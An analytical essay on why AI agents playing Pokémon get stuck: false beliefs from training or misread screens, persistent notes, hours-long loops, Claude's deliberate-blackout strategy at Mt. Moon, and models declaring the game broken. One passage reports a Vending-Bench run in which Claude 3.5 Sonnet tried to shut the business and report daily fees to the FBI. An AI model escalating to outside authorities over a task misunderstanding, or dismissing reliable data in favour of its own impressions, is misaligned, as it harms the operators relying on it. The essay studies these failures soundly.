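Some false beliefs come from what the model learned in training. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine, which can be FRESH WATER, SODA POP or LEMONADE. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants TEA, an item that does not exist in the original. Google reports that at several points Gemini 2.5 Pro believed it needed the TEA, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

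This mistake is hard to discover by playing because most of the belief is correct. A thirsty guard does let the player through in return for a drink. Failing to find the TEA in one building doesn't prove that it isn't in the next one. Gemini would have had to doubt that the item existed at all, and everything it remembered about the remakes indicated that it did.

A smaller false belief comes from roof colours. In later Pokémon games, a red roof means a Pokémon Center and a blue roof means a shop. The streams use versions of Red and Blue modified to add colour, and the roofs in Cerulean City are blue. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon*, Bradshaw's 2026 post about Opus 4.7, reports that every model at first gets the buildings in Cerulean wrong for this reason. Opus 4.7 walked past a building with "Poké" on its sign and called it the shop.

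### Misreading the screen

Other false beliefs start when the model misreads the image. In Rocket Hideout, Claude Opus 4.5 spent hours looking for the elevator that the LIFT KEY operates. At one point it mistook a pair of tables for the elevator's doors and announced that it had found the elevator. The real elevator is hard to recognise, and a commenter on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* likens it to a weird rug.

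Poor vision may not fully explain the elevator case. Bradshaw treats the search as a classic example of Claude finding what it wants to find, since it had grown "a bit desperate" by then. A mistake that Opus 4.7 made in Silph Co. is easier to interpret. According to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon*, the model mistook a door for a conveyor belt and so could not work out how to use the CARD KEY. It gave up, did something else, and understood the door only when it came back later. Claude had no reason to hope for a conveyor belt, so the misreading probably came first and caused the bad reasoning.

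A misreading does little harm if the next screenshot corrects it, but it lasts if the model writes it down. In the Pokémon Mansion, Opus 4.5 could not work out which switches opened and closed which barriers, and it kept writing its wrong conclusions in its notes, which made the puzzle harder to solve.

### Seeing what it expects near a goal

Bradshaw describes a spot in Rocket Hideout where the only way forward was over two spinner tiles to the left of Claude's character, but Claude knew that its goal was to the right. Claude came to this spot dozens of times and seemed to notice the spinners on fewer than five of those visits. It also kept trying to step onto some green boxes as if they were spinners, although elsewhere it could tell the two apart much of the time. From the same spot, it once mistook a gray wall for the elevator. It had seen the real elevator earlier, and the elevator was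 in that direction, so a correct memory may have contributed to the mistake.

Something similar happened outside the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader, where the player must use CUT on a tree to get in. Claude was looking for an open path and walked past the tree. Minutes later, after it had given up on an open path, it saw the tree on its way back.

Bradshaw concludes that Opus 4.5 notices less of what is on the screen, and hallucinates more, when it is close to its goal. He attributes this to the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much weight each part of the context gets, and warns against seeing it as a choice. In his view, the mechanism screens out what seems irrelevant, so the model cannot use that information when deciding what to do. He compares this to inattentional blindness, in which people watching the players in a basketball game may miss a man in a gorilla suit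 walking through it.

The tree is good evidence for this view, because Claude missed and then saw the same object within minutes. But Claude approached from a different direction the second time, which could have made the tree easier to see. The evidence from Rocket Hideout has another weakness, which is that Claude spent the most time near goals it could not reach, so viewers had the most chances to catch its mistakes there. Showing the model the same screenshot several times, with a different goal in its context each time, would test the effect of expectation more directly.

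Newer models seem to do this less. Bradshaw wrote his first post two weeks after Opus 4.5 came out. About two months later, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* reported that many of that post's conclusions were out of date. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* reports that hallucination near a goal had "considerably faded" by the time of Opus 4.7, though this may just be part of a general improvement in the model's vision.

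### The blackout strategy

Google lists the "black-out" strategy as another result of context poisoning. Gemini would make all its Pokémon faint on purpose to get back to a Pokémon Center, when it could have tried to walk out. Google does not say where this happened, how often, or which false belief led to it. Losing on purpose can make sense when the team has little health left and the exit is far away, because a blackout costs some money but saves a long walk. We would therefore need to know what the agent believed to tell whether the strategy was a symptom of poisoning.

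Viewers did record what Claude 3.7 Sonnet believed. In *The Blackout Strategy*, Mills describes how Claude wandered through the Mt. Moon cave for a long time and blacked out. It woke at the last Pokémon Center it had visited, on the near side of the cave. Claude somehow concluded that it was on the far side and that the way was clear to Cerulean City, the next town.

Mills sees no reason for this belief, but the road names may have contributed to it, because the road on both sides of Mt. Moon is called Route 4. A model that saw "Route 4" in the data from the game's memory could think it had come out at the other end.

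Claude then added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a post written during the run, it also deleted all its notes on the routes through the cave. This would have made sense if Claude had finished with Mt. Moon, but it still needed much of the deleted information to get through, and was left with only a short note that it had already succeeded.

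Whenever Claude went back into the cave, it now decided that it had gone the wrong way by mistake. The critic model had agreed that Claude had already passed Mt. Moon. Claude could not find an exit, so it decided that its best option was to "deliberately lose a battle" and return to the last Pokémon Center it had visited. It wrote this plan into a file called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy" and relied on that file over all its others. Outside, it bumped into walls looking for a nonexistent road to Cerulean City, wandered back into Mt. Moon, and lost on purpose again. When Mills wrote his post, Claude had done this at least eight times in a row.

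Claude probably first blacked out by accident, formed a false belief about where it had woken up, and then based its strategy of deliberate fainting on that belief. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* records that Claude had been in the cave for about 25 hours when it lost a battle and blacked out, and Mills also describes the first blackout as a normal part of the game. Engadget's account could suggest that Claude invented the strategy first and misunderstood the result, because it presents the deliberate fainting as a novel way out of the cave and then mentions that Claude wrongly believed it had crossed Mt. Moon and deleted its notes.

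This order makes the strategy look much less strange. Claude knew that a blackout returns the player to the last Pokémon Center, and if that Center had been on the far side of the cave, losing a battle would have been a quick way to get there. Claude's reasoning on the stream shows that it was still trying to reach Cerulean City and finish the game. This supports Mills, who disagrees with people who called the deliberate fainting "misalignment", meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

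Claude eventually got through Mt. Moon, slightly faster than in its previous run. Mills suggests that the improved system for notes and navigation made Claude's exploration somewhat more efficient, but also made the blackout strategy possible.

### Why eight failures changed nothing

Claude treated each blackout as a success because it woke up at the Pokémon Center, as it had expected. But a blackout always returns the player to the last Center visited, so waking up there was no evidence of which side of Mt. Moon the Center was on.

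The real evidence was that Claude kept failing to find the road to Cerulean City. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it has crossed the cave, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that if the road is there, a search will miss it half the time, while if the road isn't there, the search will always fail. Each failed search then halves the odds:

| Failed searches | Odds that the agent has crossed the cave | Probability |
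|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 9 to 16 | 36% |
| 8 | 9 to 256 | 3% |

After eight failures, this agent should be almost certain that it is on the wrong side. This calculation assumes that every search covers new ground, but an agent that bumps into the same wall twice learns little the second time. It also assumes that the agent keeps count of its failures. If its notes record only the conclusion that it has cleared Mt. Moon, it starts the ninth search as confident as it was before the first. Claude even called its imaginary route to Cerulean City "verified".

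A belief can also keep the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* reports that in Silph Co., Claude Opus 4.5 was convinced that items on the ground were worthless. It needed the CARD KEY, which was one of these items, but it rarely noticed the key and often dismissed it as an unimportant character when it did. Because of its belief, Claude did not try picking the item up, which would have shown that the belief was wrong. After weeks in the building, it picked up the key for no apparent reason.

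### How long a false statement survives

Each time the model writes a summary, it can drop a false statement or copy it. Nobody has published how often the models in these runs do either, but hypothetical numbers can illustrate why Google stresses that poisoning affects many parts of the context.

Suppose each summary has a 10% chance of correcting a given false statement. The statement then has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten summaries, which cover 1,000 turns of play in Zhang's harness.

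Suppose the same statement is in three places, such as the primary goal, the contingency plan and the summary. If the model corrects only one or two copies, it later reads a remaining one and restores the others, so it has to correct all three at once. If each correction is independent and has a probability of 0.1, the probability of correcting all three is 0.1³, or 0.001. The probability that the statement remains after ten summaries is then 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%.

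In a middle case, the model corrects the three copies separately, and a corrected copy stays corrected. The chance that at least one uncorrected copy remains after ten summaries is 1 − (1 − 0.35)³, or about 72%.

| Where the false statement is | Chance that it survives ten summaries | Average wait until it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| One place | 35% | 10 summaries (1,000 turns) |
| Three places, and each correction lasts | 72% | 18 summaries (1,800 turns) |
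| Three places, and any remaining copy restores the others | 99% | 1,000 summaries (100,000 turns) |

The last wait is about as long as Gemini's entire first run. False beliefs in the actual runs did not usually last that long, partly because corrections are not independent. A model that realises there is no TEA in the game will probably remove it from its goals and its summary at the same time, which brings the odds closer to those in the first row. The model can also discover a mistake between summaries, for example by walking through a door it believed to be locked.

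In another respect the calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that a corrected statement never returns. Gemini's memory of the TEA comes from its training, so editing its notes can't remove it. The model could delete the TEA from its goals, meet the guard again a day later, and make the same guess. This may be why Google reports that Gemini made this mistake at several points.

Making the model delete more of its notes would not solve the problem, because it can delete true statements too. A viewer commenting on *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* recalls that Claude Opus 4.6 once wrote down what the switches in Victory Road look like, which helped it with later puzzles until it deleted the note during an overzealous cleanup.

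### Playing as a newcomer, and other remedies

Zhang tried to prevent one kind of false belief by telling Gemini to play the second run as a newcomer. Gemini had to disregard what it knew about events, item locations, and where to find each Pokémon. Google says the instruction was meant to reduce hallucinations that came from training and to make the run a cleaner test of whether the model could reason its way through the game.

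Google says the instruction appears to have worked at least partially, since Gemini avoided multiple hallucinations from other games in the second run. But it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge, which Google thinks held Gemini back in a few critical places.

Such knowledge can help a lot. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* attributes much of the early lead of Gemini's first run over Claude to Gemini having memorised that the way out of Cerulean City is past a tree on the east side that the player must CUT. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze describes Claude playing a Pokémon game for which it had read no guide. Claude explored boldly but had no sense of direction, and at one point it stood facing a Pokémon Center and walked past the door. This was a single hobbyist run, and a model that has never read about a game differs from one that has been told to ignore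 what it knows.

The second run took half as long as the first, but that can't be credited to the newcomer instruction, because Zhang also used a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the harness had all its tools from the start. To measure the instruction's effect, he would have needed to run the same model in the same harness with and without it. Even if this kind of instruction works, it won't prevent some errors. It doesn't help a model tell a table from an elevator, and Claude's belief about where it woke after the blackout did not obviously come from another game.

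Another common remedy is to start again with a clean context. Willison (2025) quotes a Hacker News user who regularly has a model summarise its work, then gives the summary to a fresh copy. This clears away dead ends and distractions, and it works well if the summary is accurate. But Zhang's harness already did much the same thing every 100 turns, and any false statement in the summary would pass to the fresh copy. A reader commenting on Mills's post suggests avoiding this by giving Claude only its current aim and plan, with as little other context as possible, and asking whether the plan is a good one. A copy that had never read "cleared Mt. Moon" might well reject a plan to lose eight battles on purpose. This would not help with the TEA, however, because every copy has the same training.

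Opus 4.7 could check its beliefs more directly because its harness let it store screenshots. In Cerulean City, it mistook the Pokémon Center for a shop, then came across a second building with "Mart" on the sign. After brief confusion, it looked at its stored screenshot and concluded that the Pokémon Center was probably the building marked "Poké". A written note would have preserved only its mistaken conclusion about the first building, not the sign. According to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon*, the tool helped in minor ways but did not determine the run's outcome.

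## Loops that last for hours, days and weeks

False beliefs in the notes explain some of the longest delays on the streams. Google says context poisoning is closely related to looping, in which an agent repeats the same few actions or plans for a long time without making progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's deliberate blackouts at Mt. Moon were a loop of this kind. In other loops, the agent had correctly identified what it needed to find and roughly where it was, but still searched the same places for days.

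### How long the loops lasted

The durations below come from viewers and journalists who followed the Claude streams. They count some loops in hours and others in steps.

| Model | Place | Length | What the agent kept doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, second attempt | Mt. Moon | 78 hours | Following walls and taking the same dead ends |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, third attempt | Mt. Moon and the road outside | 69 hours | The same, then fainting on purpose |
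| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Cerulean City | Dozens of hours | Looking for the way south |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Outside Erika's gym | About 4 days, 8,000 steps | Circling the gym and trying to CUT through its roof |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Rocket Hideout | 9,000 steps | Overlooking the spinner tiles that led onward |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Silph Co. | Just over 50,000 steps | Searching the floors without picking up the CARD KEY |
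| Claude Opus 4.5 | Pokémon Mansion | 112,000 steps | Pressing switches without working out what they did |

The two figures for Mt. Moon come from different attempts at the game. Claude needed 78 hours to escape the cave on its second attempt and 69 hours on its third, when it used the blackout strategy. Some viewers number the attempts differently because they leave out the first, which was little more than a test. The 69 hours include time that Claude spent outside the cave, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. On the third attempt, Claude first blacked out after about 25 hours and crossed Mt. Moon roughly 44 hours later, once the critic model flagged that it was in a loop.

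Claude spent dozens more hours stuck in the next town, Cerulean City, according to van der Velde in *An AI's mission to 'teach' itself Pokemon Red*. To leave the city to the south, the player has to walk through a house and down a path on the right. Claude eventually got through the house, but then jumped down a ledge to talk to a character outside the gym, which put it back inside the city. Van der Velde notes that Claude had almost certainly spoken to this character before. Soon afterwards it got stuck in a back garden on the west side, where at one point it stood right next to the exit and then walked the other way.

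Viewers mostly tracked Opus 4.5 by its step count, which rose from about 48,000 to 230,000 in roughly two months, or about 3,000 a day. At that rate, Silph Co. took about two and a half weeks and the Pokémon Mansion a little over five. Viewers remember the Mansion lasting for months, which is probably too long, although the pace varied. Outside Erika's gym, Opus 4.5 took only about 2,000 steps a day, and at that pace the Mansion would have taken eight weeks.

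For comparison, *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's entire first run took 106,505 steps. The two streams count steps differently, but Opus 4.5 seems to have spent about as many steps in one building as Gemini did on the whole game.

### Silph Co. and the Pokémon Mansion

Opus 4.5 spent about 70% of its first 230,000 steps in these two buildings. It played much of the rest fairly smoothly, getting through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps and the Safari Zone, which viewers had feared would stop it, in 8,000.

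In Silph Co., the CARD KEY was in an out-of-the-way part of the building, and Claude rarely noticed it because it was convinced that items on the ground were worthless. It repeatedly checked the floors for longer than the 29,000 steps it had spent on the whole game up to that point. A commenter on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* noted in the second week that Claude was walking right next to items without picking them up.

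Silph Co. is also large, with eleven floors, and Claude had trouble keeping track of which ones it had searched. To see how much a better record would have helped, suppose the key is on one of these floors. An agent with a good record searches every floor once before repeating any, while an agent without one picks a floor at random each time.

| Chance of noticing the key when on its floor | Average floor visits with a record | Average floor visits without a record |
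|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 11 |
| 10% | 105 | 110 |

A good record nearly halves the search if the agent always notices the key. If it notices the key only one time in ten, the record barely shortens the search, because the agent has to pass the key about ten times either way. In Silph Co., Claude's belief about items therefore probably did more damage than its poor memory. A good record could even have made things worse, because an agent that had crossed off the right floor might have refused to go back.

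The Pokémon Mansion was a different problem because switches open and close its barriers, so notes can be unreliable even when the agent observes everything correctly. If Claude writes that a barrier blocks a corridor, that may stop being true after the next press of a switch. To be useful, the note would also have to record the position of the switches. Claude wrote down wrong conclusions too, so it probably had a mixture of false and outdated notes.

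Luck seems to have played a large part in ending both loops. Claude Opus 4.5 picked up the CARD KEY on a trip that looked no different from earlier ones, and viewers saw no sign that it had worked out the Mansion's switches when it found the SECRET KEY. The loops didn't end the run because nothing in the game runs out while the player wanders around, and because Claude never stopped trying. Viewers repeatedly decided the run was hopeless before Claude found the solution by chance.

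### Goals that look close

Loops are especially likely in what Google calls "topological traps", places where reaching a goal that looks close requires a long detour. On the third basement floor of Rocket Hideout, the player can see an item and the correct staircase to the south, but can reach them only by going the long way around. On Route 13, an outdoor maze, only the narrow upper passage leads through. Google also mentions a boulder puzzle in Victory Road, where the player has to ignore nearer ladders and exits.

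These puzzles are hard for an agent that decides on a few button presses at a time. The right move at the start of the detour takes the agent away from the goal. If it reconsiders its route after the next screenshot, turning back looks like the better choice.

Suppose a detour takes ten separate decisions, and the agent has a 20% chance of turning back at each one. It has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of completing the detour, so it needs about nine tries on average. The agent would look badly stuck to a viewer, even though it makes the right decision 80% of the time.

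This helps explain why the pathfinder could solve the spinner floor in one attempt, which Google says it can do if the context is not too long. The pathfinder worked out the entire route before the character took a step, so if Gemini then followed that route without reconsidering, it had no chance to turn back halfway. The model could evidently plan well enough to solve the maze, at least when it treated the maze as a single problem.

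Google doesn't report how often Gemini got stuck in these places compared with equally large mazes without such a trap. However, viewers saw the same pattern in Claude, which had a different harness. In Mt. Moon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept taking an obvious wrong route because it was closer than the longer correct one. Opus 4.5 spent 9,000 steps in Rocket Hideout, which also fits the pattern because the spinners it overlooked led away from its goal.

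The harness may have contributed to the loop in Rocket Hideout, because by then it labelled spinner tiles the same way as obstacles. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* counts this among the changes that made the hideout easier overall, but at this spot the labelling may have made the only way forward look blocked.

### Going back to familiar places

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet got lost, viewers saw it return to the places its notes mentioned most often, although it should have looked somewhere new. In one case, it reached a ladder in Mt. Moon that it had rarely found before. It immediately decided to run back to another ladder, which it had seen hundreds of times, to check whether that one led anywhere.

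This habit reinforces itself because each visit to a place gives the agent more to write about it. Suppose Claude's notes mention one ladder nine times and another once. If Claude chooses between them in proportion to their mentions, and each visit adds one mention, the second ladder will get on average only a tenth of the visits, however long this goes on. A good explorer would go to the second ladder next because the notes contain so little about it.

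Claude sometimes repeated attempts that it had clearly recorded as failures. It could write that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed" that no passage led through the eastern wall of the cave, then test the wall again the next time it came by. A human player would probably have been too bored or frustrated to do this. A commenter on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* suggests that models may need something like boredom to avoid loops. The commenter had expected Claude to run as far as it could in every direction, but it often moved one square up, thought for a long time, and moved one square down again.

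Another reply describes Claude spending days looking for an entrance that was 30 tiles to the right, without ever walking more than 20 tiles that way. Viewers could picture the whole map, but Claude had to judge from its notes whether it had gone far enough, and a note like "I searched to the right" could have made the search look finished.

Gemini had better protection against this because its harness included a map and a visit counter. It still got into loops, so counting visits isn't enough unless the model gives the count enough weight when it decides where to go.

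### Repetition in a very long context

Another possible cause is a long context. Google reports that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal and gives no figures. It distinguishes between finding a fact in a long text, which Gemini 2.5 Pro does well on standard tests, and using a long text to work out what to do over many steps.

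A plausible explanation for these loops is that language models learn to continue text in a way that fits what came before. If the context contains hundreds of turns in which the character walks back and forth between two staircases, one more such turn fits well. The failed attempts are then examples to copy as well as evidence that the plan doesn't work.

A loop also produces a long, repetitive history, so an observer can't tell from the history alone whether it caused the loop or resulted from it. To test this, a researcher could restart a stuck agent from the same saved position, with the full history in some trials and a short, accurate summary in the others. If the agent came up with new plans more often with the summary, the long history would be at least partly responsible for the loop.

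Shorter contexts can hide loops from the agent. One viewer observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's short-term memory was much shorter than one lap of Mt. Moon. If the record of recent play covers 100 turns and a lap takes 150, it never shows the agent passing the same place twice. Each lap looks like the first unless the summary mentions the earlier ones. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that Opus 4.5 was much better than earlier models at noticing repetition within its context, and suggests this is why it broke out of loops faster. This would help more outside Erika's gym, where a lap is short, than in Silph Co., where a full search covers eleven floors.

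*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, gives some evidence from outside Pokémon on whether loops begin when an agent's memory is full. In the experiment, language models ran a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Every model tested had some runs that went badly wrong. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and some fell into what the paper calls "meltdown" loops, from which they rarely recovered. Viewers of Claude Plays Pokémon discussed these results while Claude was stuck at Mt. Moon.

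Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when each run failed and when its context became full, and concluded that the failures did not come from memory limits. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed its goods had arrived before they had, failed to stock the machine, and eventually tried to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, Claude treated the charges as a crime and tried to report them to the FBI. This looks much more like Claude's false belief at Mt. Moon than a model running out of memory.

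The result is still compatible with Google's observation. In most of the Vending-Bench experiments, the model could read only about the last 30,000 tokens, so even a full context was far shorter than those in which Google noticed repetition. The experiments show that a model can fall into a loop without a very long context, but they do not show whether a very long context makes loops more likely.

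### Escaping with DIG and starting over

Many loops lasted so long because the agent lost progress it had already made. Viewers consider the move DIG especially harmful to Claude. When Claude became confused in a cave with boulder puzzles and used DIG to get out, it had to solve the same puzzles again, often without remembering its earlier solutions.

Suppose a cave has three puzzles, and the agent has a 0.3 chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs on average 1/0.3, or about 3.3, attempts for each puzzle, so 10 in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, it has to solve all three in a row, which takes on average 1/0.3 + 1/0.3² + 1/0.3³, or about 51, attempts.

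Two cases in between are more realistic. The agent might use DIG after only some of its failures, or it might have notes that let it repeat the puzzles it has already solved.

| What happens after a failed attempt | Average attempts to solve all three puzzles |
|---|---|
| The agent stays and keeps its progress | 10 |
| It leaves after one failure in five and forgets its solutions | 15 |
| It leaves after every failure but can repeat its solutions from notes | 17 |
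| It leaves after every failure and forgets its solutions | 51 |

Forgetting and leaving are much worse together than separately, so either change removes most of the extra work. An agent that leaves less often needs about 15 attempts. One that leaves just as often but has perfect notes needs about 17, even though each repeated solution counts as an attempt.

Viewers disagree about how much DIG would have hurt Claude Opus 4.7, which finished the game without ever having a Pokémon that knew the move. When it found the item that teaches DIG, no Pokémon on its full team could learn it, and it later threw the item away to make room. One viewer calls this a lucky break, given how much progress earlier models had lost because of DIG. Another thinks DIG would have wasted time in Victory Road but would not have ended the run, because Opus 4.7 wrote good notes on the boulder puzzles and solved each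 of them again several times without much trouble. If the second viewer is right about the notes, Opus 4.7 was closer to the third row of the table than to the last, and DIG would have set it back much less than it did earlier models.

Each of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's deliberate blackouts took it out of Mt. Moon, sometimes when it was making substantial progress towards the exit.

### Jev loops without writing anything

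Jev, the system that finished Pokémon Red in September 2026, is a decision model made by TypeSafe. Its loops were much faster than Claude's. TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un’IA con l’aiuto di Claude Opus 5* reports that Jev crossed the same ladder in Rock Tunnel, a cave in the middle of the game, 124 times in ten minutes. Jev receives a list of options with some facts about each, but does not see the screen. It returns its choice with a measure of its confidence.

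These figures come from Andrew Boyd, who ran the experiment. His company sells a platform for building AI agents, so he had an interest in showing that Jev could finish the game, but little reason to exaggerate how often it walked up and down a ladder.

Jev made about one decision a second before Boyd slowed it down. If the loop happened at that speed, Jev made around 600 decisions in those ten minutes and crossed the ladder about once every five decisions. Taking the ladder must have looked like the best choice at both ends. If the facts Jev received did not include that it had just come from the other side, it had no basis for choosing differently the next time.

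In a poker test, Jev made the same mistake in all five runs. In *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, backnotprop (2026) gave Jev a straight and told it that the opponent held a flush, which beats a straight. Each time, Jev answered that it was ahead and bet everything it had left. A poker hand ends after such a mistake, but a mistake in Pokémon can return the player to where they started, and a model that gives the same answer to the same question will then make it again.

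The remedies on Boyd's stream changed Jev's input and its speed. Claude Opus 5, which adjusted the options when Jev got stuck, cut the text sent to Jev by about two thirds and replaced numbers with words. To curb repeated actions, the program also slowed down to one decision every six seconds. At that speed Jev can make only 100 decisions in ten minutes, so it could no longer cross the ladder 124 times in that period. Slowing down doesn't by itself stop Jev from looping, though, and TecnoAndroid does not report whether the share of repeated decisions fell.

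The kind of options also mattered. In a separate experiment by Christian Mathiesen, Jev at first had to choose individual buttons and did not get out of the starting town. Larger actions plausibly help for the same reason the pathfinder helped Gemini. When one choice covers more of the route, the agent has fewer chances to turn back.

Jev is good evidence that an agent can loop without anything like the panic that Google described. It wrote no alarmed thoughts that could influence its next decision, and it kept no notes that could preserve a false belief. To loop, an agent only has to make a choice that leads back to the same situation, then make the same choice again.

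This does not show that language models loop for the same reason. Claude could read a record of its recent failures, and it varied its actions a good deal within loops, at one point trying to cut through the roof of a gym. Something kept that record from changing its behaviour, perhaps a false belief, a goal that looked close, or a search too long to fit in the context. Nobody has examined Claude's internal activity during one of these loops, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that a model pushed towards desperation does not always sound desperate.

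Still, the text that viewers could read during Claude's longest loops does not sound like panic. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* credits Claude with "inhuman patience" after describing its four days outside Erika's gym, and viewers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet complained that it never became impatient enough to try something else. Panic is more likely to matter when a model uses DIG. Viewers say that Claude used it when it was confused and desperate, and Google lists escaping with DIG among the thoughts that Gemini kept repeating when its team was weak. By using DIG in that state, an agent could turn an ordinary difficult cave into the kind of loop in the last row of the table above, where every failure sends it back to the beginning.

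## Deciding that the game is broken

An agent that keeps failing at the same obstacle may conclude that the game is broken. The best-known example is a story that Claude once wrote a formal letter asking for Pokémon Red to be reset. The story resurfaced in 2026, when a blogger asked Claude Opus 4.7 for its favorite moments of being stuck. Opus 4.7 included the letter in its list and attributed it to Claude's frustration.

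### Tracing the letter

A language model can easily invent or embellish such a story, so the list is poor evidence by itself. But the story is older than Opus 4.7. Dexerto's *What is Claude Plays Pokemon?*, published early in the public stream's run, dates the letter to June 2024, after Claude got stuck in a corner. The same sentence and Opus 4.7's list both mention that Claude kept trying to run from battles, so the two accounts probably come from one source.

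That source seems to be Anthropic. Blockchain News' *Anthropic AI's Claude Experiences Glitch During Testing* cites a post by the company on X on 25 February 2025. It says Claude got stuck in a corner during early testing, believed something was malfunctioning and requested a reset. The article is mostly about cryptocurrency prices and reads as if a machine wrote it, but it agrees with Dexerto on the corner and the reset, though it doesn't mention a letter.

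In MLOps Community's podcast interview *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), Hershey says he first tried the game in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and posted clips for his colleagues on Anthropic's internal Slack. The public stream began eight months later, so viewers could not have recorded or logged the letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably wrote it. The request for a reset is credible, but none of these accounts quotes the letter or identifies the corner, and the letter remains unconfirmed. Only the 2026 list mentions frustration.

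Summify's *Claude Plays Pokémon Hackathon*, a machine-made summary of a video with Hershey, reports that older versions of Claude would often declare the game "bugged" and request a reset when they were stuck, while newer versions mostly kept trying. This is only moderate evidence, since such summaries can garble what a speaker meant.

### What the models blamed

The evidence for the 2025 cases is better because viewers could read the model's reasoning. More cases come from *Research Notes*, an April 2025 post by an anonymous hobbyist who ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red in nearly identical harnesses.

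| Model | Place and date | What it concluded | What the obstacle was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A corner, June 2024 | Something was broken and the game needed a reset | Getting out of the corner |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Cerulean City, early 2025 | The game might be broken | It had not talked to a character called Bill |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Cerulean City, by April 2025 | The gym was the "Trashed House" and the game's memory was mistaken | It had confused two buildings |
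| Models in the hobbyist's harness | Various places, April 2025 | The label giving their location was "clearly in error" | They were wrong about where they were |

A policeman blocks the house that leads south from Cerulean City until the player helps Bill, who lives north of the city. Claude was right that the way was closed, and trying again at the house would not have opened it. Viewers saw Claude walk in circles, enter the same buildings and complain that the game might be broken. An agent that looks only at the blocked house can't easily tell whether the path will open after an event elsewhere or stay closed for good.

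Engadget reports that this run ended after about 35,000 actions because Claude never realised it had to talk to Bill. One viewer recalls that the stream's administrator called some runs "cursed" and held a poll on whether to start over. Claude had once asked for a restart too, but the poll was held for a different reason. The game was working, but by that viewer's account Claude's notes had become almost entirely false, an extreme case of context poisoning.

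The claims about the location label are stranger, because the harness reads the label directly from the game's memory, which makes it far more reliable than the model's reading of the picture. According to *Research Notes*, models without the label made up a location and carried on as if it were true, while models with the label often argued that it must be wrong. One model speculated that it had teleported four cities away. Only a stern instruction to place absolute trust in the label suppressed this reasoning.

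To reject the label, a model has to trust its own impression over the data. In April 2025 that impression was likely to be wrong, since the same models regularly mistook open ground for a building and then searched it for a door. Later models could still have similar doubts, and Claude Opus 4.6 at one point doubted that a switch existed.

### When something really was wrong

Gemini 2.5 Pro once got stuck because of a real fault in its setup. On the Cycling Road, a long slope, the player's character rolls south unless something is in the way. Google reports that Gemini ended up on a tile that it could leave only to the north. A person can press the buttons fast enough to ride back up, but Gemini couldn't because Zhang's harness puts a delay between presses.

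Gemini tried other exits for four hours before escaping with FLY. A softlock is a position from which no available input allows progress, so the tile was not strictly a softlock for Gemini, but it would have been for an agent without FLY. Such an agent would have been right to ask for help, and Zhang reserved the right to intervene in the second run for this kind of limitation.

Gemini would have been right to suspect that something was broken here, but the suspicion would not have got it off the tile. It escaped with FLY because it kept looking for a different kind of action. A model that decided after ten minutes that only a reset could help might have stopped looking before it tried FLY.

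The original game has bugs too. One requires the player to talk to an opponent twice to get the LIFT KEY, so Zhang told Gemini to do this. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* quotes him as saying that the makers fixed the bug in Pokémon Yellow, a later version. Because of his hint, nobody learned whether Gemini would have tried a second time on its own. An agent that blamed the game here would have been right, but it would not have needed a reset, since talking to the man again is enough.

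Agents therefore shouldn't rule out faults. But a fault that makes Pokémon Red unwinnable must be very unlikely, given how many people have finished it. Faults in the harness are more likely, because one person wrote it and kept changing it while the model played.

### How overconfidence leads to blaming the game

How quickly an agent should suspect a fault depends on how often it expects to fail when nothing is wrong. Suppose an agent starts with a 0.1% chance that the puzzle in front of it is broken. If the puzzle is broken, every attempt fails. If it is sound, each attempt fails with probability *q*. After *n* failures in a row, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the puzzle is broken:

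0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × *q*ⁿ)

An agent that expects to fail a working puzzle 20% of the time should see five failures in a row only about once in 3,000 tries (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). After five failures, a broken puzzle is the better explanation, and the agent should give it a probability of 76%. For an agent that knows it fails working puzzles 90% of the time, five failures in a row are unsurprising (0.9⁵ = 0.59), and it should give a fault a probability of only 0.2%.

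| Failure rate the agent expects on a sound puzzle | Belief in a fault after 5 failures | After 10 failures | Failures needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 99.99% | 5 |
| 50% | 3% | 51% | 10 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 66 |

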